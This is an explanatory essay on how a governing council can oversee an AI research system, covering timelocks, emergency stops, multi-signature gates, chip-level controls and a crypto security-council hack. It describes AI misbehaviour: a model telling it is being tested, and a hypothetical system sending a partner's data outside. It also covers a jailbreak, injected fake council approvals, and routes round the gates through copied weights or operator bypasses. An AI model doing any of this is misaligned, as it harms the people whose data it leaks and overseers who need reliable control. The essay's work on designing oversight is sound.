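Reuters reports that Anthropic also postponed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Amodei said the delay let the company move more people into security and monitoring, and that they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number comes from the company and doesn't indicate how serious the issues were, but his account gives a better idea of what a company can do during a delay than a promise to wait would.

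Testing may also fail to settle the question. 80,000 Hours reports that when outside testers examined OpenAI's model Astra, the model could tell about half the time that they were testing it, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was safe. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. More days of the same tests might not have helped. The outcome depended on the rule for an inconclusive result and on whether anyone but OpenAI could apply it.

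### Waits that end by themselves

Some delays end automatically after a set time, while others end only when someone approves the decision. The difference matters most when reviewers have found no problems or have not reviewed the decision.

| Wait | Length | How it ends | If nobody examines anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The council's timelock | 48 hours | By itself, unless the council cancels the decision | The system gets the permission |
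| Anthropic's wait | 14 days | By itself | Anthropic may use the model to improve later ones |
| Amodei's proposed legal wait | 60 to 90 days | By itself, unless an agency extends it | Every company may do so |
| The US review window | 30 days | By itself, and the government cannot block the launch | The company may release the model |
| Anthropic's delay to pre-training | At least six weeks | When Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety | Training should not begin |

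A wait that ends automatically prevents reviewers from blocking a decision through neglect. If an agency has ten examiners and a hundred models to review, most of the models will still proceed after 90 days, at the risk of going unexamined. If the wait ends only on approval, the same shortage of examiners creates an unintended ban, and companies will press for quick approvals to clear the backlog. It also matters who gives the approval. Anthropic will extend its pre-training delay if its safety work is not far enough along in January, but it makes that judgement itself.

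Amodei's legal proposal falls between the two, because the wait would end by itself but an agency could extend it. The agency would have to notice a problem, understand it and order an extension before the wait ends, so the rule for the length of a timelock applies to the agency as well. If its tests take 70 days and its legal process another 30, a 60-day wait will end before it can act.

The council could combine the two types for its most dangerous permissions. After the vote, the 48 hours would run as usual, but the permission would take effect only once a named examiner had filed a signed report on what it allows. The report would have to show that she had studied the permission, but she would not have to approve it. If no report arrived within seven days, the approval would expire and the council would have to vote again. Because the examiner could delay a permission by not filing, the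 charter should also name a deputy who can file the report in her place.

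## Emergency stops that skip the delay

A delay gives people time to catch a mistake before it takes effect, but delaying a decision to stop a harmful system lets the harm continue. Suppose the research system starts copying confidential data to a machine outside the company at noon on Monday. If every council decision had to wait 48 hours, the copying would continue until at least noon on Wednesday, even if all nine members voted to stop it within minutes. Shortening the timelock to one hour would not solve the problem, because data would still leak for that hour and the council would have too little time to examine new permissions.

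The council's emergency stop therefore skips the delay. Any three members can order it without notice and without persuading the other six, so the power needs its own limits.

### A narrow power to pause

The charter should list what the three members may order, such as halting all experiments or suspending one permission. If it let them take "any necessary step", they could dismiss the head of the project and call it an emergency measure. The charter should also name the triggers for these orders, such as a suspected data leak or a bypassed control. If members have to record which trigger they are relying on, others can check that claim against the evidence.

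If a stop expires automatically after 14 days, its supporters have to convince the full council to confirm it, whereas otherwise its opponents would have to gather votes to end it. Within a day or two, the members who ordered the stop should publish a report stating what they saw, what they stopped and why it could not wait. They can hold back details that would help an attacker until staff have fixed the flaw.

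Finally, the emergency power must not loosen any restriction, or three members could use it to get around the seven-vote rule. This limit is harder to draft than it looks, because an order to pause the monitoring software, for example, would leave the research system less restricted. The charter should therefore define a stop by its effect on what the system can do.

### Vetoes and security councils in blockchain groups

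Blockchain groups have long experience with a related power, the veto. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) examined 48 public DAOs on Ethereum, chosen mainly for the size of their treasuries in May 2024, and found that 38 allow someone to cancel a submitted proposal.

Half of the 48 vote on the blockchain, where programs can carry out whatever passes. Nine of these let a proposal's author cancel it, and 11 give a veto to a named authority, typically a wallet that needs several people's signatures. The other 24 vote elsewhere and rely on trusted people to carry out the result. Those people can veto a decision by not carrying it out.

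The veto protects a DAO from bugs discovered after the vote, and from people who buy enough voting tokens to pass a malicious proposal. Pahari and colleagues reviewed ten attacks by such buyers. Five failed, in each case because a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. But an attack on Yuan Finance succeeded when the group's vetoer did not use the power.

Compound, the lending service, had no vetoer when attackers targeted it in July 2024. Two of the attackers' proposals had already failed, so opponents probably expected the third to fail too. It passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, and more than four-fifths of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes. Compound's members appointed a vetoer afterwards.

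Veto power also centralises control. At Venus, another DAO, most votes supported a proposal to take over the treasury, and the vetoer cancelled it. This saved the money, but a vetoer could also overrule the majority for a bad reason. An AI council can limit the damage by allowing vetoes only on decisions that loosen restrictions, so that a vetoer can at most keep the system's existing permissions in place. Vetoes can also expire. For example, the council could pass a cancelled decision again after 30 days, and the vetoer could not cancel it a second time on the same grounds.

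Some DAOs give such powers to an elected or appointed council. At the ENS DAO, which governs a naming system for blockchain addresses, any four of the eight council members can cancel a malicious proposal, but the council has no other powers. The council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, has much wider powers and can change the network's software immediately in an emergency. Code4rena's *The Security Council Elections within the Arbitrum DAO* describes an emergency as a critical problem, such as a threat to users' funds.

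Arbitrum has several safeguards on this power. According to the Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council*, the DAO elects all 12 council members, and *AIP 6* (2023) provides for replacing six of them every six months. An emergency action needs the approval of nine members. Routine upgrades needed seven when ChainSecurity's *Security Council AIP* assessed a proposal to raise that number to nine. The DAO also approved an upgrade of the council to meet requirements set by L2BEAT, which rates networks like Arbitrum. Members must take part in security drills, document all their actions and publish a transparency report, according to *Security Council Members*.

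Greater powers require more approvals. ENS requires half its council to cancel a proposal, while Arbitrum requires three-quarters to change software that protects over $14 billion. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* advises against reducing the council's role to a veto, and a veto would not stop thieves who are already exploiting a flaw. A smaller power and a lower threshold are enough for the nine-member council, because once three members have paused the research system, staff can repair it under the ordinary rules.

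### Triggers fixed in advance

Fear or hopes for the project may sway people who decide during an emergency what counts as one. Medical trials deal with this by setting the stopping rule before any results arrive. A data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians, independent of the trial's sponsor, reviews the results during the trial and recommends whether to stop it.

Checking a trial's data repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose 100 patients have died in a trial with two equal groups. If the treatment has no effect, chance alone will divide the deaths 61 to 39 or more unevenly about 3.5% of the time. This probability is called the *p-value*, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%, so a 61 to 39 split would be significant. A committee that checked the data five times and stopped at the first significant result would stop about 14%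 of trials of treatments that have no effect.

The Haybittle–Peto boundary, a common stopping rule, corrects for this by requiring a p-value below 0.1% at every check before the last. With 100 deaths, that means a split of at least 67 to 33 between the two groups. Committees often accept weaker evidence for stopping when a treatment seems to be causing harm, for much the same reason that the council needs fewer votes to stop a system than to loosen its limits.

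The council faces the same problem if it checks the research system's error rate every week. If each check has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 93%. Lowering the chance per check to 0.1% cuts the yearly figure to 5%, but real problems then take longer to detect. Such a rule suits gradual changes that show up in many observations. The system might do its worst damage in a single action, so a serious event such as a data leak should trigger a stop without a statistical test.

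### Pausing first and judging afterwards

Software can act on a fixed trigger before any member has read the alert. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), a preprint about economies of AI agents with different owners, proposes such a trigger. In its design, agents write the working rules, software carries them out and people act as judges. If monitoring software detects suspect work and the judges fail to respond, an automatic freeze halts the work.

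People set the thresholds for a freeze, and the agents cannot change them. The software must record the work before anyone evaluates it, so that nobody can invent the evidence later. The judges can then examine the record and penalise the agent's owner. Ruan and Zhang's experiment tests whether making agents answerable to their owners leads a whole artificial economy to behave as people intend, so it provides little evidence about how well people would judge frozen work.

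For the council, an automatic freeze could last 24 hours while three members decide whether to turn it into a full stop. The charter has to specify what happens if they don't respond. If the system is released by default, a freeze over a holiday weekend could expire before anyone looks into it, but if the system stays frozen, one faulty sensor could halt the research indefinitely. A safer compromise is to let the system resume only its least risky experiments until someone has reviewed the alarm.

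### The shutdown of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government stopped two of Anthropic's AI models with a few hours' notice. No collective body voted on this, but the episode shows how an emergency power works when hardly any of these limits apply.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had given Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. Jassy spoke to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, the same day.

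Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

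Lutnick's department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence to export something. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that such a letter takes effect immediately and avoids the public consultation a new rule would need. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

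The legal basis was also uncertain. The department cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied its order to foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether using a model over the internet counts as an export.

The two sides gave conflicting accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A White House official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Another said the National Security Agency had reviewed Amazon's findings and saw evidence of a serious vulnerability. A person familiar with Anthropic's position said nobody had begged, and that the White House had set a 90-minute deadline without describing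 the threat. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* relays both versions.

Anthropic said that the technique amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had exposed only minor vulnerabilities. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reports that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the result. Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risks, not on a phone call.

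The administration said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that this was impossible because a model that can repair insecure code can also find its weaknesses. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. The company also promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to provide more staff and computing power for joint work.

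*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) describes how Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5 on 26 June. His department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable was available again the next day. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

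The stop took effect within hours and left time to investigate, which is the first thing an emergency stop should do. If the jailbreak was as dangerous as Sacks claimed, waiting for a full review would have been reckless. But the order had no published trigger, no body that had to confirm it and, as far as Anthropic's account shows, no end date. An open-ended stop also gives whoever controls it bargaining power. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the government's voluntary process for new models. Three council members could similarly refuse to end a stop until managers conceded an unrelated matter, so the charter should let a stop continue only on the grounds stated in the original order.

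Anthropic did not object to a blocking power in principle. Days before the order, Amodei had argued that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks. He said the power should cover only cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate these risks. He also said that officials should rely on third-party assessments and that the law should prevent political favouritism and arbitrary decisions (quoted in Forecast International, *Echoes of Export Control Past*, 2026).

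Forecast International points out that the government did act on one of the four risks, apparently after an outside assessment. It says Amodei's essay might therefore weaken a legal challenge by Anthropic. Rozenshtein replies, in effect, that Amodei presumably didn't have in mind a letter with no standards, based on disputed facts. The disagreement is mostly about procedure. In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The legislation Amodei outlined in November would apply the idea at an earlier stage, by letting an agency keep a new model out of AI research for longer instead of recalling it from customers.

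A careful statutory process could still be too slow for a jailbreak that criminals are already using. The law would need both a power to stop a model at once and a hearing within a fixed time, after which the stop ends unless the agency has proved its case.

### One stop, followed to day 14

At 9:40 on a Monday, monitoring software reports that the research system is sending files to an unknown outside machine. The council's engineer, its lawyer and one outside member sign a stop, listing a suspected data leak as the trigger. Staff suspend the system's experiments and its network access. The next day, the three members send their report to the rest of the council, which appoints an investigator from outside the project.

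The stop will lapse at 9:40 on the Monday two weeks later, so the last working day for a vote is Friday, day 11. Under the council's checklist, members must receive the motion and the evidence five days before they vote, so the investigator has only until day 6 to provide the evidence. A better charter would require the stop order to set the date of the confirmation meeting and would allow the evidence to arrive as late as a day before the vote.

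Suppose the charter does this, and the investigator learns that the system found an unfiltered connection and used it to send out a partner's unpublished data. Six members vote to confirm the stop, one more than necessary, and it continues past day 14. The council's rules set no end date for a confirmed stop. Restarting the system would give it more freedom, so it would count as a loosening decision and need seven votes and a 48-hour wait. Three members who disliked the research could then keep the system off long after engineers had closed the connection. A limit of, say, 60 days on confirmed stops would prevent this.

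Suppose instead that the unknown machine was the company's own new backup server, which nobody had added to the monitor's list. Only two members vote to confirm the stop, so it lapses at 9:40 on day 14 and staff restore the system's previous permissions. They don't need a loosening vote because the council never permanently withdrew those permissions. The three members should face no penalty for an honest mistake, since a penalty might make them hesitate during a real leak.

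The hardest outcome is that only four members vote to confirm the stop because the evidence is unclear. The stop then lapses even though nearly half the council fears a leak. Before day 14, the four could propose a milder restriction, such as letting experiments resume without network access, which might win a fifth vote.

### Renewing a stop again and again

If a confirmed stop lasts 60 days, the five members who confirmed it can renew it each time it expires. After a year of renewals, the council will in practice have ended the research without anyone having proposed ending it.

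One remedy is to require more votes as a stop is renewed. The council could require five votes to confirm a stop, six for the first renewal and seven for any later one. South Africa's constitution has a similar rule for states of emergency. A declaration lasts at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs a majority of the Assembly's members, and each later one needs 60%.

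Suppose five council members want the research to end regardless of the evidence, and each of the other four has a 0.1 chance of wrongly seeing a danger. The five can always confirm a stop alone. If renewing the stop takes six votes, they need at least one of the other four to err, which has a 34% chance of happening. If it takes seven, at least two must err, and the chance falls to 5%.

The higher requirement can also end a stop that the council still needs. If the danger is real and each of the nine members recognises it with probability 0.8, at least seven will do so only 74% of the time. The council can accept that risk because a majority can still restrict the system by tightening its permissions in an ordinary vote, with the usual notice. Five determined members could still end the research this way, but they would have to propose it openly and defend it at a meeting.

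## Keys, hardware and training that tie the system to the body's decisions

The rules for confirming and renewing a stop matter only if somebody has to act on the result. Suppose three members of the council order a stop at 9:40, but the project's manager has a deadline on Friday and leaves the experiments running. The order is valid under the charter but has no effect on the research system. Four kinds of tie between the council's decisions and the system can address this problem, and they differ in what happens when the manager refuses.

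The weakest tie is a *promise*. The company has said it will follow the council's decisions, and it loses some trust if the manager ignores one and anyone finds out. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for AI research is such a promise. A company can also withdraw a promise that becomes expensive.

A *legal duty* to obey the council adds a penalty for disobedience. The duty might come from a statute or from the company's contract with its research partners. Legal orders can work quickly, as when Anthropic switched off Fable within hours of the government's letter. But a court will usually act against the manager only after his experiments have run, and lawmakers can grant exemptions. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, argues in *d/acc* (2025) that shutdowns enforced by law are much more likely than technical ones to end up with exemptions for armed forces and other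 favoured users.

A *technical gate* is software or hardware that blocks an action unless the required people have approved it. If the company's computers start experiments only with a current permission, the manager can't meet his deadline by ignoring the council. He would have to break the gate or persuade its administrator to open it.

The company can also *train the system* to respect valid decisions, so that it halts its own experiments when it learns of the stop, even if the manager has bypassed the gate. In principle this tie is the strongest, because it applies wherever the system runs, but it is also the hardest to check. Nobody can predict whether a model will obey an order to stop as confidently as software can verify a signature. A council should therefore rely on the gate and use training as a backup.

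### Signatures and shared keys

A gate usually identifies people by their digital signatures. Each member has a *private key*, which is a secret number, and a matching *public key* that anyone may see. A member's device combines the private key with the exact text of a decision to produce a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the member's private key produced the signature and that nobody has changed the text since.

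The simplest form of k-of-n approval uses *separate signatures*. Each member signs the same decision with her own key, and the gate counts the valid signatures from different members. For a loosening decision, it would require seven out of nine. The record shows who approved. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, measured the overhead for software packages that add skills to robots. Requiring three signatures instead of one enlarged the signature file from 457 to 1,200 bytes, and checking a batch of packages took about two and a half times as long. This overhead would be negligible for a council that makes a few decisions a month.

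With a *threshold signature*, each member holds part of one signing key. The members' devices jointly produce a single signature without any device ever holding the whole key, so the gate checks one signature however many people took part. Qin and colleagues decided against FROST, a scheme of this type, because the signers' devices would have to exchange messages both when they create the key and when they sign. The signature also doesn't show which members took part, so a council that votes by name would need a separate record.

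*Secret sharing* splits an existing key into pieces, any k of which restore it. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line, while a single point leaves every slope possible.

Suppose any two of three members should be able to recover the secret number 7. The secretary picks a random number, say 3, and adds it to the secret once for the first member, twice for the second and three times for the third. She counts from 0 to 10 in these sums, starting again at 0 after 10.

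| Member | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7 + 3 = 10 | 10 |
| Second | 7 + 6 = 13 | 2 |
| Third | 7 + 9 = 16 | 5 |

If the first two members compare shares, they can work out that the step from 10 to 2 on this clock is 3. They go back one step from 10 and find the secret, 7. The first member alone knows only that the secret plus one step makes 10. The step could be any number from 0 to 10, and so could the secret, so her share alone doesn't narrow it down. Real systems use an enormous prime number instead of 11. For a threshold of seven, they replace the line with a curve that takes seven points to determine.

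Once the members combine their shares, the complete key exists on some computer, and whoever controls that computer can copy the key and use it again without them. The secretary who made the shares has also seen the key. Secret sharing therefore suits a key that members seldom need, such as one that unlocks an encrypted backup. For regular decisions, the council would do better to have members sign separately, because each signature applies to only one text.

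### Stolen keys and absent members

Requiring more signatures makes theft harder but also makes it harder for the rightful holders to act. Suppose five people hold keys. Thieves steal each key with probability 0.05, and each holder is reachable with probability 0.9, all independently.

| Signatures needed, of five | Thieves have enough keys | Enough holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 99.999% |
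| 2 | 2.3% | 99.95% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 91.9% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 59% |

Raising the number of required keys from two to three makes thieves about 20 times less likely to succeed and lowers availability by less than one percentage point. Raising it from three to five reduces an already small risk, but the holders then fail to act about four times in ten.

The theft figures assume that thieves must take each key separately. If all five holders use the same device, and there is a 1% chance that a flaw in it exposes every key, the chance that thieves get three keys rises from 0.12% to 1.1%. Requiring all five signatures would still leave the risk at 1%. Buying devices from different makers and keeping them in different buildings reduces the risk more than raising the threshold would.

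At the same theft rate, thieves would collect seven of the council's nine keys about once in 39 million attempts. They would collect three keys, which are enough only for a temporary stop, about once in 120 attempts.

### Halted agents and robot skills

Two preprints from 2026 apply k-of-n approval to AI systems. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) covers language-model agents that have halted and cannot safely restart themselves. In its design, monitoring software halts an agent whose behaviour has drifted from an approved baseline. If the drift persists, the agent has no authority to change the baseline and carry on. A registered person must decide whether it resumes, stays halted or needs a new baseline.

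The software assembles the evidence, including the time, the cause and a hash of the agent's activity log. A person then adds a decision, a reason and a scope, and signs the whole record so that nobody can later attach the signature to different evidence. For more serious decisions, several people sign the same record separately.

Fernandez tested this version with three signers in seven scenarios of 1,000 events each, and all 7,000 results matched his expectations. The software accepted every record in the three scenarios with enough genuine signatures. It rejected every record in the other four, of which two had too few signatures, one included a forgery, and one counted the same person twice.

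A separate test shows why each approval needs its own number. When the software checked only that an approval was recent, it would accept the same approval 1,000 times within five minutes. Once the software also recorded each approval's number, it accepted only the first submission. Without such a check, someone could reuse the council's permission to restart the research system after one halt to restart it after the next.

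The five-minute limit would not suit a council, whose decisions need days of notice and then a 48-hour timelock. The council's gate would have to accept much older evidence and rely on the event number to catch repeats. Fernandez also excludes unreachable signing devices from his proof that every halt gets resolved, although the availability table suggests that they will often be a problem when the threshold is high.

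In the robot preprint, each site keeps its own list of trusted public keys. Before installing a package, the site's software checks that enough trusted parties have signed it. A hospital might require signatures from the manufacturer, the hospital and a regulator. Qin and colleagues tested three signing rules against five attacks, with 1,000 trials for each combination and 15,000 in total. The rules required one signature out of one, two out of three, or all three. The software blocked every package that was altered, had a forged signature, or came from a publisher that was unknown or no longer trusted. It blocked 97.6% of attempts to install an outdated version.

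These rates were identical under all three rules because no attack used a stolen key that the site still trusted. Extra signatures should reduce the danger from such keys, so the case for them rests on the mathematics rather than the trials.

Both preprints test whether software checks signatures correctly, not whether people judge well. A genuine signature doesn't show that the signer understood what she approved. In Fernandez's largest experiment, a program made the 1,800 decisions that a person would normally make. Under the default settings, it let the agent resume every time, and this counted as a success because no halt was left unresolved.

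### Chips that need weekly permission

A software gate protects only the computers it is installed on. Buterin suggests building a gate into AI hardware. Each industrial-scale AI machine would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives weekly signatures from each of three major international bodies, at least one of which would have no military ties. Consumer devices would be exempt.

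The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not authorise one company's computers while cutting off another's. Buterin wants this all-or-nothing rule because it makes favouritism difficult. The scheme is meant to make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. He would support it only if he became convinced that making people legally liable for the harm AI does was too weak.

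The council's members have to act to stop their system, but the machines in this proposal all stop if any one of the three bodies fails to sign, whether deliberately or by accident. Suppose each body independently misses one weekly deadline in a thousand. The three must produce 156 signatures a year, so the chance of at least one accidental worldwide halt in a year is 14%. If each signature stayed valid for two weeks, a body would have to miss two deadlines in a row to cause a halt, and the yearly risk would fall below 0.02%. A deliberate halt would then take up to a week longer.

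Under the all-or-nothing rule, the bodies also cannot stop one dangerous company without stopping hospitals and weather forecasters that use the same kind of hardware. A pause would be so disruptive that the bodies might hesitate to use it even when they should. Buterin himself calls both liability and the hardware pause "temporary stopgaps", because in five years a laptop may be able to do what takes a supercomputer today.

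### Who may change the rules on a chip

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or *flexHEGs*, would give chips more detailed rules than run or stop. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, argues that governments can impose safety rules effectively only if they can be sure that nobody will get away with breaking them. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two main parts. A *guarantee processor* monitors how an AI chip is used, and a *secure enclosure* protects the chip and the processor from physical tampering.

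Such a chip could report its use to outsiders in a form they can verify, or it could enforce rules itself, for example by blocking the training of any model above a certain size until the model passes safety checks. People will need to revise the rules because AI changes quickly, and whoever controls the revisions will hold the most important power in the scheme.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, propose giving this power to a small set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states. The manufacturer would put their public keys into each processor during assembly. The basic arrangement has three rules:

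- **Changing the rules** takes signatures from every approver.
- **Each set of rules expires** after, say, three months, and the chip then locks.
- **Extending the current rules** takes only a fraction of the approvers, such as a majority.

With three approvers, any one of them can block a change but cannot shut the chips down, because the other two can extend the existing rules. Under Buterin's scheme, one body could both block changes and shut the chips down. The expiry date forces owners to install new rules instead of keeping old ones that suit them better.

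Any number of approvers required for an extension creates problems. If one approver could sign alone, a state might publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. If two of the three must sign, two states can threaten to let every chip lock unless the third gives in. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers every signature, which would make conflicting approvals hard to hide, but they leave the details to further research.

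Unanimity also applies to new restrictions, so a single government could veto one that all the others consider urgent. The council's charter, by contrast, makes stopping easier than loosening. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the approver most willing to take risks would largely determine how much risk the system tolerates. They prefer unanimity because major states fear that a majority would use the rules against them, for instance by slowing a type of chip that one country depends on. A threshold vote is possible, but each major state would probably demand enough votes to block a change alone.

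A more serious objection is that one state might find a way to disable the restrictions on its own chips. It could then veto any update while its rivals' chips went on obeying the rules. Aarne and Petrie think this possibility might make enforced rules unacceptable to important states. They think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable, because a state that detects cheating can respond at once if its own chips are unrestricted. A company's council doesn't face this problem in the same form, because it oversees one system and has no rival that would benefit from being the only one to break the rules.

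States would also have to trust the chip's design. If two blocs distrusted each other, each could supply its own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock whenever the two processors' outputs differed. Even a perfectly secure processor could enforce only rules that engineers can express as a program. Whether a calculation is harmful often depends on what someone later does with the result, which the chip cannot detect.

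In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie described flexHEGs (flexible hardware-enabled guarantees) as a proposed technology. Companies were already using some of the necessary security components, mostly for commercial purposes, but these would often be too weak to withstand a determined government. The second part of the series, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), covers versions ranging from purpose-built hardware to software changes alone. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the think tank IFP, calls for a publicly backed research programme. Blockchain methods for group control of AI are no more advanced. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, by Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, reported in August 2026 that decentralised governance had yet to see real adoption in mainstream AI.

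### Orders that a model can recognise

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and behaviour that the company trains its models to have. Under it, Claude should not undermine legitimate human oversight, including people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down the model. When the parties that Claude answers to disagree about safety, Anthropic makes the final decision through its official processes. The company justifies this by its current legal responsibility for Claude, not by any special wisdom, and regards a model that chooses its own overseer as dangerous in itself.

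Claude may disagree with a decision and decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not deceive or sabotage its overseers or resist a shutdown. If it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights or is training it without authority, it should withdraw its help and become passive. The constitution distinguishes an official decision from an order by an employee acting alone, much as a charter distinguishes a valid decision from a void one.

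The model still has to distinguish legitimate instructions from injected ones. Suppose the research system reads a document containing the sentence "The council has voted 8–1 to allow rented machines." A council member may have written it, or an attacker may have planted it. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, points out that agents have no runtime signal that separates the two. The preprint cites a 2025 survey of 30 agent systems, only one of which signed its requests cryptographically.

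Part of the constitution's answer is that Claude should be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic, and warier of instructions that unlock new behaviour than of instructions to be more careful. The research system could likewise pause at any plausible request to stop but require proof of any new permission. An attacker could then waste the company's time with false stop messages, which is tolerable for experiments. A system that schedules hospital staff would need proof even for a request to stop.

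Dalugoda, whose company sells security for AI agents, proposes a signed token that records who authorised a task, what the task covers and when the authorisation expires. Each agent that passes the task on adds an entry to the token. Two people can approve a task jointly if the second issues a token that refers to the first person's token. The scheme can reveal a missing or forged authorisation, but it doesn't check whether an agent's action matches what the person meant. In the first version, a single issuer's key signs every entry, so anyone who steals that key can forge the whole chain of entries.

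Ordinary software should verify the council's seven signatures and confirm that the timelock has ended, then pass the result to the model through a channel that documents and users cannot write to. If the model verified the signatures itself, an attacker could try to manipulate it into accepting an invalid one.

Even if the check is perfect, it remains uncertain whether training will make the model respect the result. Developers can run thousands of tests in which they order a model to stop, and count how often it complies. But a model that recognises a test, as OpenAI's Astra often did, may behave differently when the order is real.

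### Lost keys

Members can lose keys as well as have them stolen. If three of the council's nine keys are permanently lost, the other six members cannot reach the seven signatures needed to give the system new permissions. If replacing a key also takes seven signatures, they cannot fix the problem. If each key has a 5% chance of being lost, the chance of losing at least three is 0.84%. The chance of thieves getting at least three is the same if each key has a 5% chance of being stolen.

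An easy replacement procedure would fix this but help thieves. If one administrator can issue new keys, a thief can get one by deceiving her. A reasonable compromise would let six members replace a key after a seven-day wait. The registered holder would be notified on the first day and could object if she still had the key. If four or more keys disappeared at once, the charter would need to provide for an outside trustee who could confirm members' identities in person.

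A stolen key should stop working as soon as it is cancelled. In Fernandez's design, the software keeps accepting records signed before the cancellation and rejects later ones. The robot system has no central cancellation, so someone has to delete the key at every site, and a thief can use it wherever it remains. The council should also cancel a member's key on the day she leaves, because otherwise three former members could stop a system they no longer oversee.

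### Copied weights and operators outside the gate

Even a perfect gate controls only the machines behind it. An AI model consists largely of its *weights*, the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. The council's stop would not halt that copy. Anthropic could withdraw Fable from everyone because customers used it on computers Anthropic controlled, but it could not have withdrawn weights that people had downloaded.

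The company can make copying less useful by encrypting the weights and releasing the decryption key only to machines behind the gate. Rules built into chips would reach further, since they would bind a stolen copy on any chip that enforces them. But Buterin's hardware proposal exempts consumer devices, and Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors could still obtain small amounts of unregistered computing power under theirs. They also note that a state able to make its own chips could resume producing unrestricted ones, though this would take long enough for others to notice and react. A copied model keeps its training at first, but a thief who has the weights can retrain it to ignore the council.

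People inside the company may not need a copy. In the robot system, anyone who can write to the folder of trusted keys can add their own key and then approve their own packages. Qin and colleagues say that no cryptography in the gate prevents this. By default, their software installs packages from unknown publishers with only a warning, and even in strict mode an operator can skip the check for a single installation. These exceptions help engineers during an emergency, but a manager trying to meet a deadline can use them too.

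The list of members' keys therefore needs as much protection as the permissions themselves. Fernandez allows changes to his list of signers only through a signed decision, and the council could require seven signatures for any change to its own list. Whoever administers the software that enforces this rule should not work for the research project or report to its manager. The gate should also send a log of every change and every skipped check to a machine outside the company's control. Occasionally, an outside examiner could use the project's administrator account to try to start a harmless experiment that nobody has approved. If the experiment runs, the project can still act without the council's approval.

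## What members know when they vote

A technical check can confirm that enough members signed a decision, but not that they understood it. In April 2026, thieves emptied accounts at Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, using genuine approvals from members of its security council.

### The approvals at Drift

Any two of the five members of Drift's security council could approve the use of its administrative powers over the platform, and no timelock delayed the result. Garcia (2026), in *Latest crypto hack sees thieves make off with $280 million*, reports that the attackers duped the council into approving transactions that would happen weeks later. The members thought these were routine. On 1 April the attackers used the approvals to take over the council's powers, and they took about $280 million before Drift suspended deposits and withdrawals.

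The software worked as intended, because two of the five members had approved. Four rules might have helped, each at a different point.

| Point in the attack | Rule | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before members approved | Someone other than the requester states plainly what the approval allows | Members learn that they are handing over control |
| When they approved | Four of the five must approve | The attackers have to deceive two more people |
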